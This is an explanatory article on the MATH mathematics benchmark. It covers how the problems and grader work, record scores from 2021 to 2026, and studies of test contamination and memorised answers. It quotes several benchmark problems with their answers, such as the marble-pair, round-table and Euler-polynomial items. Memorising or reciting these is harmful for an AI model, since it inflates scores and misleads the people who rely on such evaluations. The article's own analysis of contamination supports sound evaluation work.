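# AI scores on the MATH benchmark since 2021

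## What the MATH benchmark measures and the first scores in 2021

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Researchers use it to measure how well AI systems, mainly language models (programs that learn to continue text), solve problems that require more than routine calculation. Dan Hendrycks, at the University of California, Berkeley, and seven co-authors published it in 2021. The best model they tried answered 6.9% of the test problems correctly. By 2024 the best scores had passed 90%, and the leading models now score too close together for the test to distinguish them. People often cite the rise in scores when they argue about how fast AI is improving.

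MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) drew its problems from decades of contests, including the AMC 10 and AMC 12 (papers for pupils up to tenth and twelfth grade) and the AIME, a harder exam for those who do well on the AMC. The dataset has 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them. Each problem belongs to one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The first few questions of an AMC 8, the exam for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME questions are often level 5. Levels are relative to the subject, so the hardest prealgebra problems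 and the hardest precalculus problems are both level 5. Every problem has a worked solution, and diagrams are written in a drawing code called Asymptote, which a text-only model can take as input.

### How the grading works

In one of the paper's examples, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble, plus three identical yellow ones, and the problem is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellow marbles and six pairs that combine two of the four colours. The worked solution in the dataset ends with the 7 inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame, and a model that writes out a solution has to box its answer the same way. The grading code checks only the boxed answer. AG2, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, documents the code's functions in *math utils*. They find the last boxed element in a response, remove the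 box and test whether the contents match the reference answer.

The code rewrites the two strings in a common form before comparing them. It ignores spaces and accepts answers with or without units, so "7 marbles" should pass as 7. It treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. It gives no partial credit.

The grading procedure does not check the reasoning, so a model can get full marks for an invalid solution that ends in the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), given that a and b are positive, a > b and ab = 8. Their largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, wrote a series of inequalities that do not follow from one another and ended with 8. That is the correct answer, because the expression equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which is smallest when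 a − b = 4. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues call such solutions false positives in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study, and suspect that MATH is more prone to them than other domains.

Graders also sometimes reject correct answers. OpenAI concedes in the notes to *PRM800K*, the dataset it released with that study, that its own grader does this, though less often than MATH's original rules. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, reports replacing the grader on its public leaderboard and rescoring 3,751 models on the hardest MATH problems. The new grader raised the average score by 4.66 points. Scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek almost tripled, because those models typically put their answers in a box and the old grader searched for a set sentence. A gap of a few points between two published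 scores may therefore come from the graders alone.

### Which problems, and under what conditions

"A MATH score" can refer to three different sets of problems. The full test set has 5,000 problems. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 that Lightman and colleagues drew from it uniformly at random so they could use the other 4,500 for training. MATH Level 5 is the 1,324 test problems rated most difficult, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its own tests. A model should score about the same on MATH-500 as on the full set, but scores on Level 5 tend to be lower. In 2021, the best GPT-2 model solved around 15% of level 1 problems and around 4% of level 5 problems.

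A model's score depends on the test conditions as much as on the problems. The simplest measure is single-sample accuracy, where the model gives one answer to each problem. With majority voting, the model answers the same problem many times and the most common answer counts. If a model gets a problem right on four tries in ten and its six wrong answers are all different, a single sample will be right 40% of the time, but a vote over many samples will be right nearly every time. Lightman and colleagues had a separate grading model pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Some developers also let a model use a calculator or run code, which removes arithmetic slips and lets the model count cases by brute force (the marble problem would take a few lines). Prompts also differ in whether they include a handful of solved examples and whether they ask for a chain of thought, the written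 steps before the answer.

Chance adds its own blur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the problems in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Take a model that scores 65.5%. On 5,000 problems the standard error is 0.7 points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 67%. On 500 problems it is 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 61% to 70%.

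A smaller test set also makes it harder to compare models. Miller gives the example of a hypothetical second model that scores 63.0% on the full test set, where a problem-by-problem comparison shows that the 2.5-point gap is statistically significant. With 500 problems, the same calculation gives an interval from roughly −2 to +7 points, so it is unclear which model is better. The formula covers only this kind of chance variation. A faulty grader, or test problems that leaked into the training data, can shift a score by any amount without widening the interval.

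### The scores in 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of its successor, GPT-3, with size measured by the number of parameters, the values set during training. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on the 7,500 MATH training problems. "Few-shot" models had only eight example problems in the prompt, with answers but no working.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy |
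|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuned | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuned | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuned | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuned | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuned | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot | 5.2% |

Oddly, the smaller and older model came out ahead. The likely reason is AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), a body of practice material that the authors built alongside the benchmark. It holds over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that the authors generated with the mathematics software Mathematica. The GPT-2 models trained on it first. The GPT-3 models could not, because OpenAI's interface did not allow training on that much data. In an early workshop version of the paper,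 Hendrycks and colleagues report that the largest GPT-2 scored 5.5% without AMPS and 6.9% with it. In the full paper they add that AMPS brought the smallest GPT-2 level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 130 times its size. (They put that GPT-3 at 5.2% in the text and 5.6% in the table; the comparison survives either way.)

The researchers also tried adding 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from the website Math StackExchange, and accuracy fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. They took this as a sign that AMPS was more useful than the StackExchange data. But 0.2 points is ten problems out of 5,000, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the extra data made no visible difference.

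The strangest finding in hindsight is that the largest GPT-2 did worse when it wrote out a full solution before answering. Its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, a drop too big to put down to luck. Hendrycks and colleagues guessed that the model wrote a wrong step and then built on it. Even when they gave the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 the entire reference solution except for the final answer, it got only about 40% right, although in many cases the answer follows immediately from the last line.

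### Six students and twenty problems

To gauge human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random problems from the test set to six university students studying computer science. Four of the students had co-written the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. They had one hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 out of 20, one who was ambivalent about it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A student with a perfect AMC 10 score and several appearances at the USA Mathematical Olympiad got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who missed two problems because of arithmetic errors.

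The human figures of 40% and 90% that go with the benchmark come from scores of 8 and 18 out of 20, so they are imprecise. For 18 out of 20, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103%, which is impossible because no score can exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the formula rests on the central limit theorem, a large-sample approximation that breaks down on tests with fewer than a few hundred problems. The Wilson score interval, one of the replacements considered in the paper, is built for right-or-wrong data and gives roughly 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20 and 22% to 61% for 8 out of 20.

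All six students also worked on the same 20 problems, so an easy set would have raised every score. One question asks which number other than 15 has a square of 225. Another, which would take most people far more than three minutes, asks for the minimum of a sum of two square roots, the second of which contains a further root, √(1 − x²). The paper calls the exercise rough and adds that experts with enough time should in theory reach 100%. The exercise does show that the problems are hard for clever people in a hurry, and that all six students did far better than any model at the time.

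### The 10³⁵ estimate

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to match even the student who scored 8 out of 20, or 40%. They assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

The arithmetic can be retraced from the paper's table. GPT-2's accuracy rose 1.5 points, to 6.9%, between 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters. That fifteenfold increase is about 1.18 tenfold steps, so accuracy rose roughly 1.3 points per step. Reaching 40% would take another 33 points, or about 26 more steps at the same rate. Multiplying 1.5 billion (about 10⁹) by ten 26 times gives about 10³⁵ parameters. The largest GPT-3 model had a little over 10¹¹.

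The exponent is much less certain than it looks. Each of the two GPT-2 scores has a standard error of about a third of a point, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 points, which implies between 10²⁵ and 10⁷⁹ parameters. Nobody could build a model of either size, so the practical conclusion is the same across this range, provided that the straight-line trend continues. But four models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters, are weak evidence that it will continue across 26 more powers of ten.

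"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that larger models alone would not be enough. It said that increasing model size was solving most other text-based tasks, but that strong results on MATH would probably need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". Its estimate varied only the size of GPT-2, which was trained the same way each time and gave its final answer directly. The paper suggested that writing out the steps might raise accuracy once models stopped confusing themselves with their own mistakes.

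## Record scores reported by developers, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 record of 6.9% lasted a little over a year. In June 2022 a team at Google reported 50.3% with Minerva, a language model with 540 billion (about 5 × 10¹¹) parameters. That was far fewer than the 10³⁵ parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues had projected for a score of 40%.

### Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, which scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They kept the formulas when cleaning the web pages, so the model could learn from the equations as well as the prose.

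The prompt contained four solved problems from the MATH training set, and Minerva wrote out a chain of thought before its final answer. It had no calculator and could not run code. It scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% with majority voting over 64 answers. The extra training added about 25 points and the voting about 17. Minerva wrote a chain of thought in all of these runs, so the figures do not measure how much that contributed. Writing out the steps had lowered GPT-2's accuracy in 2021, but by 2022 it was the normal way to take the test.

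Results for the smaller versions show that training data mattered more than size, the only factor varied in the 2021 projection. Increasing PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised its score only from 1.5% to 8.8%, while the mathematical training alone raised the 8-billion version's score from 1.5% to 14.1%. With voting, the mathematically trained 62-billion version reached 43.4%.

The jump from 6.9% to 50.3% overstates one year's progress. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, which OpenAI had already made public, and it scored 19.1%, so the published record was out of date before Minerva broke it.

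The researchers also read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems to check the reasoning. About 8% of the correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. The share was 30% at level 5, but that represents only a few solutions because the sample had just 20 problems per level.

Voting over 64 answers per problem already gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy that voting over a much larger number would give. Yet the 62-billion-parameter model got the right answer at least once in 256 tries on 84.5% of the problems, nearly twice the share it got right by voting. Some of those right answers were luck, but the researchers estimated that the share would still be more than 68% after a check of the reasoning. A right answer therefore often lost the vote, and a better way of choosing among the answers could add a lot of points without any change to the model.

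### Grading the steps

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write solutions one step per line, and trained a separate model to grade them. They compared outcome supervision, in which the grader learns from whole solutions to predict whether the final answer is right, with process supervision, in which it learns from people's judgements of the individual steps.

The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a valid but misleading step. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to about 12,000 problems. Because these labels are expensive, the researchers favoured solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current grader. The grader must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions.

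The finished grader gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score. Ten steps at 95% each score 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If one step drops to 20%, the score falls to about 0.13.

GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Majority voting got 69.6% of the problems right, a grader trained with outcome supervision got 72.4%, and one trained with process supervision got 78.2%. The gap between voting and outcome supervision is only 14 problems, which could be chance. The grader trained with process supervision got 29 more problems right than the one trained with outcome supervision, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

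The two graders had trained on different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers therefore repeated it with smaller models that all trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large process-supervised grader instead of by people. Process supervision again produced clearly better results.

Lightman and colleagues set aside 500 MATH test problems as MATH-500 and included the other 4,500 in their 12,000 training problems. They did this to reduce overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training problems instead of something general. OpenAI released the labels, and a model trained on them can't be fairly tested on the full test set, so other developers have a reason to report scores on MATH-500.

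### GPT-4 and the code interpreter

Published scores for GPT-4 varied with the prompt. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 42.2% for the plain model, 50.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 53.9% with a method that feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as hints. Google's Gemini team reported in *Gemini* (December 2023) that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 53.2% with four examples in the prompt, which the team said was higher than all competing models.

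But Zhou and colleagues, who worked at universities, not OpenAI, had already reported a score of 84.3% with GPT-4 in August. They used a version that could write and run Python programs, and they let it answer each problem 16 times.

This version, GPT-4 Code Interpreter, writes a few lines of code, reads the output and continues, often fixing its own code as it goes. With one answer per problem, it scored 69.7%. It scored 73.5% when the prompt also told it to verify its answer with code. Verifying in words instead did not help, and it scored 69.3%. A vote over 16 answers, with more weight given to those the model had verified, raised the score to 84.3%.

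Letting a model run code changes what the benchmark tests. Lewkowycz and colleagues had looked at 201 problems that the smallest Minerva model got wrong and the middle one got right, and attributed 70 of the failures to miscalculation and 82 to bad reasoning. A program prevents most miscalculation and can also replace the reasoning. For example, to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 and have digits that add up to 10, a contestant needs some argument to cut down the cases, while a program can try all 999 numbers. SymPy, the library that GPT-4 used most, does symbolic algebra and can solve many equations outright. Turning a problem into a program is a useful skill, but the contests were not written to test it. Geometry gained only 0.6 points from the verification prompt, and even the final system scored only 64.9% there, against 95.6% in algebra. The researchers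 suspect that geometry problems often depend on seeing a diagram.

Zhou and colleagues compared their 69.7% with the plain model's 42.2%, a gain of 27.5 points. However, OpenCodePapers, an archive of benchmark leaderboards, lists the same code model at 60.8% when it was not running code. By that comparison, running code added about 9 points, and the remaining gain of nearly 19 points presumably came from a newer version of GPT-4 or a better prompt.

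### Past 90%

Google probably published the first score above 90%, in May 2024, for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics. Wccftech's *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*, a press report, quotes Google's figures as 80.6% from a single sample and 91.1% when the system chose among 256 samples. Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* gives the standard Gemini 1.5 Pro's score as 67.7%. Google had given the specialised model extra training and extra computing time to explore possible solutions, and Synthedia points out that nobody outside Google could tell how much each had helped.

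Four months later, OpenAI's o1 passed 90% with one answer per problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 94.8% for o1, compared with 85.5% for its early version, o1-preview, and 60.3% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model.

OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning. The model made many attempts, each a long chain of thought, and the training strengthened whatever earned a good result. OpenAI published few details of the method but reported that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was not working. GPT-2 had seemed to lack these abilities in 2021. OpenAI also found that accuracy on a harder exam kept rising as it used more computing power for training and gave o1 longer to think about each problem.

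The 94.8% is almost certainly a score on MATH-500, since OpenAI had put the other 4,500 test problems into training data the year before. One answer could also be much longer than it had been for Minerva, which could write at most 512 tokens per solution. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest computing setting. *MATH 500*, by the testing company Vals AI, mentions a problem on which o3 Mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model, wrote about 2,700 tokens and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote more than twice as much text.

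### Saturation

OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that MATH was "no longer effective at differentiating models". Scores from 2025 models support this. Artificial Analysis measured 99.4% on MATH-500 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 99.2% for both OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. Vals AI's scores were lower, at 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 96.2% for xAI's Grok 4 and 96.0% for GPT-5 as of January 2026.

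The two evaluators differ by 3.4 points on GPT-5, more than the 2.2 points that separate first place from tenth on the Vals AI list. The difference could come from the grader, the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed. It could also come from the problems, because Vals AI says it drew its own 500, which may not be the same sample. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is two problems out of 500. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

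Some of the remaining errors are basic. In an example that Vals AI published, a model had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It rewrote the sum as 3 plus three squared cotangents, which it calculated as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, but the model wrote 8 and answered 11 instead of 12.

The table lists the main scores with their conditions. "MATH" alone means the exact sample is uncertain, and the last two rows use the models' dates.

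| Date | System | Score | Problems | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | PaLM | 8.8% | full test set | one answer | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 33.6% | full test set | one answer | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | full test set | vote over 64 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 42.2% | MATH | plain model, no code | Zhou and colleagues |
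| May 2023 | GPT-4 with step grader | 78.2% | MATH-500 | best of 1,860 | Lightman and colleagues |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% | full test set | one answer, runs code | Zhou and colleagues |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 84.3% | full test set | weighted vote over 16, runs code | Zhou and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 53.2% | MATH | four examples in prompt | *Gemini* |
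| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised | 80.6% | MATH | one answer | Wccftech |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised | 91.1% | MATH | chosen from 256 | Wccftech |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | probably MATH-500 | one answer, long reasoning | OpenAI |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 99.4% | MATH-500 | evaluator's run | Artificial Analysis |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | 500 problems | evaluator's run | Vals AI |

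Listed by date, the scores rise unevenly and drop sharply in late 2023, because some come from a single answer per problem and others from choosing among many. Scores from choosing among many answers were at first about a year ahead of scores from single answers. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022 by voting among its answers, and GPT-4 matched that without voting in 2023. In May 2023, reaching 78.2% took 1,860 solutions per problem, but by May 2024 a model could roughly match that score with a single answer. The lag then shrank, and o1 passed Google's 91.1% in four months.

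### Harder tests

Once MATH could no longer distinguish the best models, OpenAI turned to the AIME, the exam that supplied many of MATH's hardest problems. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o solved about one problem in ten. o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% by voting over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring model picked from 1,000 answers. The AIME was able to distinguish models for only a short time, and its scores are coarse because each question on a 15-question paper is worth almost 7 percentage points.

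MathArena runs models on recent competitions, including the AIME and olympiads that require full proofs. Epoch AI combined MathArena's results with a difficulty scale that extends well beyond MATH's five levels. By the time of GPT-5, in 2025, public models were scoring more than 95% on problems rated up to 5. GPT-5 scored more than 67% on problems rated 6 or 7.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of Gemini had earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The year before, the company's systems had needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into formal languages. Olympiad graders read the whole argument, so a right answer with bad reasoning would have earned few points, although it earns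 full marks on MATH.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes FrontierMath as a set of 350 newly written problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research, with the 50 hardest in Tier 4. Only the final answer is graded, as in MATH, but nearly all the problems are private and only twelve are public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also has the statements of all 300 problems in the lower tiers.

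## Independent re-runs and tests for memorised answers

Developers obtained their record scores with different prompts, graders and numbers of attempts. Epoch AI removed most of those differences by running more than 40 models itself, with the same prompt, on MATH Level 5, the 1,324 hardest test problems.

### One prompt for every model

Epoch AI prompts models to solve each problem step by step and end with a line reading "ANSWER:" followed by the answer. A model that leaves out this line gets no points for the problem, even if its mathematics is right. Epoch AI grades the answers in three ways. A string matcher applies simple rewriting rules, as MATH's original grader does. A symbolic checker also recognises mathematically equal expressions. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, checks whether the answer matches the key, and Epoch AI's charts normally use its results.

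Epoch AI published these scores, among others:

| Model | Version | Level 5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 67% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 68% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 53% |

The best score in the table almost quadrupled in 15 months. Chance cannot explain the rise, because with 1,324 problems the 95% interval is at most about 2.7 points either side of each score.

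OpenAI's scores need caution because its later models may have trained on most of this test. In 2023 the company moved 4,500 test problems into training data, probably including about 1,190 from Level 5. But other developers' models improved too. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 36% in its February 2024 version to 67% in its September version.

Level 5 scores lag well behind scores on the full test. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's full-test score as 76.6% when it launched the model. Level 5 makes up 26.5% of the test, so if GPT-4o solves 48% of those problems and a share r of the rest, then

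0.265 × 48 + 0.735 × r = 76.6

and r is about 87%. The two inputs come from different prompts, though, and that matters a lot here. OpenAI's o1 announcement put GPT-4o at 60.3%, which would make r only about 65%.

By early 2025, o3-mini led on Level 5 problems, according to Epoch AI. Later that year, Epoch AI used the subset again to measure the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5's 99.4% on MATH-500 suggests that little room for improvement was left by then. It missed three of the 500 problems, about 132 of which should be Level 5. Even if all three were Level 5, GPT-5 solved about 98% of the Level 5 problems. Epoch AI's description of the subset as "not yet saturated" is out of date.

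### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models. In late 2024, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's tests was Microsoft's Phi-4, which trailed o1 by 29 points on Level 5. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came within 2 points of o3-mini.

Nearly equal scores this close to 100% understate the real gap between models. If two models score 97% and 95%, the weaker one makes two-thirds more errors, though it is only 2 points behind. However much the stronger model improves, it can gain only 3 more points, because the test has no harder problems for it to solve.

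Measuring the lag of open-weight models in months, across many benchmarks, avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The estimate in October 2025 was about three months. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months as of October 2026, so near-parity on one saturated mathematics test is weak evidence of near-parity in other skills.

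### Why a score might fall

To test whether a model has seen the problems before, researchers alter them and check whether its score falls, because running the same problems again cannot show this. A lower score has at least three possible explanations.

- **Memorised answers.** The model recalls the answer to a particular problem, so changing the numbers should be enough to defeat it.
- **Over-practised methods.** The model has learned a routine for a type of problem. New numbers should do little harm, but it should go wrong when a small change makes the routine unsuitable.
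- **Harder problems.** The altered version demands more skill, and people would also do worse on it.

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a review of 52 benchmarks, Deveci and Ataman (2025) face the same ambiguity when models score lower on a new test than on an old one. The new test may be harder, or contamination (test problems in the training data) may have inflated the old scores.

### Looking for copies

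Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for memorisation in 2022. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had answered correctly and most consistently across its attempts, reasoning that these were the most likely to be memorised. A program compared the problems with the mathematical web pages in the training data, and the researchers read the 250 closest passages. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

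They also reworded or renumbered 20 problems that the model had got right, and found that it did not do clearly better on the originals. In a third check, they compared the model's solutions with the reference solutions. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 attempts closely matched the reference solution, and these matches were usually short. Excluding the close matches barely changed the voting score.

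Wholesale copying therefore looks unlikely. But the search covered only the web pages, not the scientific papers or PaLM's original training data, and 20 altered problems are too few to reveal a modest effect.

Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, fares much worse. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems, and answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

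In one example, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Although nothing in those words points to 2²⁴, a Qwen model added the real problem's condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect nth power and correctly answered 7.

Some endings can be guessed without memorisation. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. Given 60%, it completed none. It also completed none of the 100 problems in a May 2025 version of another test, LiveMathBench. Its 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 is therefore very hard to explain without contamination.

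Memorisation also matters for research on training methods. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues got the same result, then tried random rewards on long arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. On those problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised. Arithmetic is a different task from competition problems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the completion results.

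Showing that a model knows the text of a problem does not show how much that knowledge raises its score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set mixed into their training data. The extra points from contamination vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. However, the largest model had 344 million parameters, and a much bigger one might learn a method from a leaked solution and keep some of the benefit when the numbers change.

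Searches for exact copies can also miss many reworded problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that most problems in the coding tests it covers have at least one reworded equivalent in open training data. The same may be true of MATH, since some of its problems circulate on the web, but the paper's evidence is only about code.

### Changing the numbers

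The largest reported drop on altered MATH problems dates from early 2024. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems as short programs that could generate new versions. They produced three versions of each and counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three right. GPT-4's score fell from 1,299 problems (25.98% of the 5,000) to 541 (10.82%). Relative drops among the models tested ranged from 58%, for GPT-4, to 80%.

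Requiring a model to get all three new versions right lowers scores even without memorisation. A model with an independent 80% chance on each version would get all three right only 51% of the time. But scores fell nearly as much with a single new version, so the scoring rule cannot be the main explanation for the drop.

Other parts of the design are more of a problem. The models answered without a chain of thought, and the researchers expected better prompting to narrow the gap. Some of the new problems were also harder than the originals, and some may have been faulty. One original problem has a spinner with four sections, labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5. The program that generates new versions can add up to five more labels, while the text still describes four sections. GPT-4 solved the original but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, as it was instructed to do when it could not answer.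 Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its first success was spurious, but the reply was sensible if the new versions had too many labels.

A better example of memorisation involves Euler's polynomial n² − n + 41, which gives prime numbers for many small values of n. The problem asks for the smallest positive n at which two consecutive values share a factor greater than 1, and the answer is 41. Some models got this right, but none solved the altered versions. The number 41 is famous in connection with this polynomial and appears in the question, so a model can produce it without reasoning.

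Newer models hold up much better. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 level 5 problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. The simple version, usually with different numbers, can be solved by the original method. The hard version also changes little of the text, but the original method no longer works. They ran 18 models on all three sets, without letting them run code. Six of the results:

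| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

On the original problems, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher than in Epoch AI's Level 5 results, and o1-mini scored 13 points higher. The 279 problems may be easier than the average Level 5 problem, or the prompts and graders may explain the gap. Either way, comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons with other studies.

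MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised for mathematics, shows the pattern expected from memorised answers. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training set but only 5% of those from the test set. When the numbers in the training-set problems were changed, its score on them fell to 7%.

o1-mini lost nothing on the simple versions, and GPT-4o lost 5 points, or 14 problems. Even the Qwen model, a further-trained version of the one that could finish MATH-500 problems from their openings, kept 88% of its score. Most of its correct answers on these problems therefore did not depend on recalling an exact answer, though practice on the same methods may well have helped.

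Some models give different answers when a problem's wording changes but its mathematics does not. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that renaming characters or writing "$5" as "5 dollars" changed three models' answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of word problems simpler than those in MATH. These percentages are not drops in score, because an answer can also change from wrong to right.

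### Changing the method

All 18 models in MATH-Perturb did worse on the hard versions of the problems. The paper's headline figures are the drops from the simple versions to the hard ones, which were 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. From the original problems to the hard versions, the drops were 15.8 and 14.3 points.

Some of this is due to added difficulty. Huang and colleagues say that the hard versions require deeper understanding and harder skills. For example, the annotators raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers so large that trying every case was impractical. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that even new numbers alone can make a problem harder, because they alter the mathematical constraints.

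But some of the errors seem to come from reusing what the models had learned from the original problems. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the probability that three chosen at random sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. In another problem, o1-mini listed every solution, as the original required, when the new version required only the smallest.

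Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of these two models, all on problems whose easier version the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. o1-mini solved the easier version but failed the harder one on 20% to 21.5% of the 279 problems, so memorisation would account for about 8 points, or half, of its drop. Because the sample was only 20 errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 points. Greater difficulty and ordinary mistakes would explain the rest.

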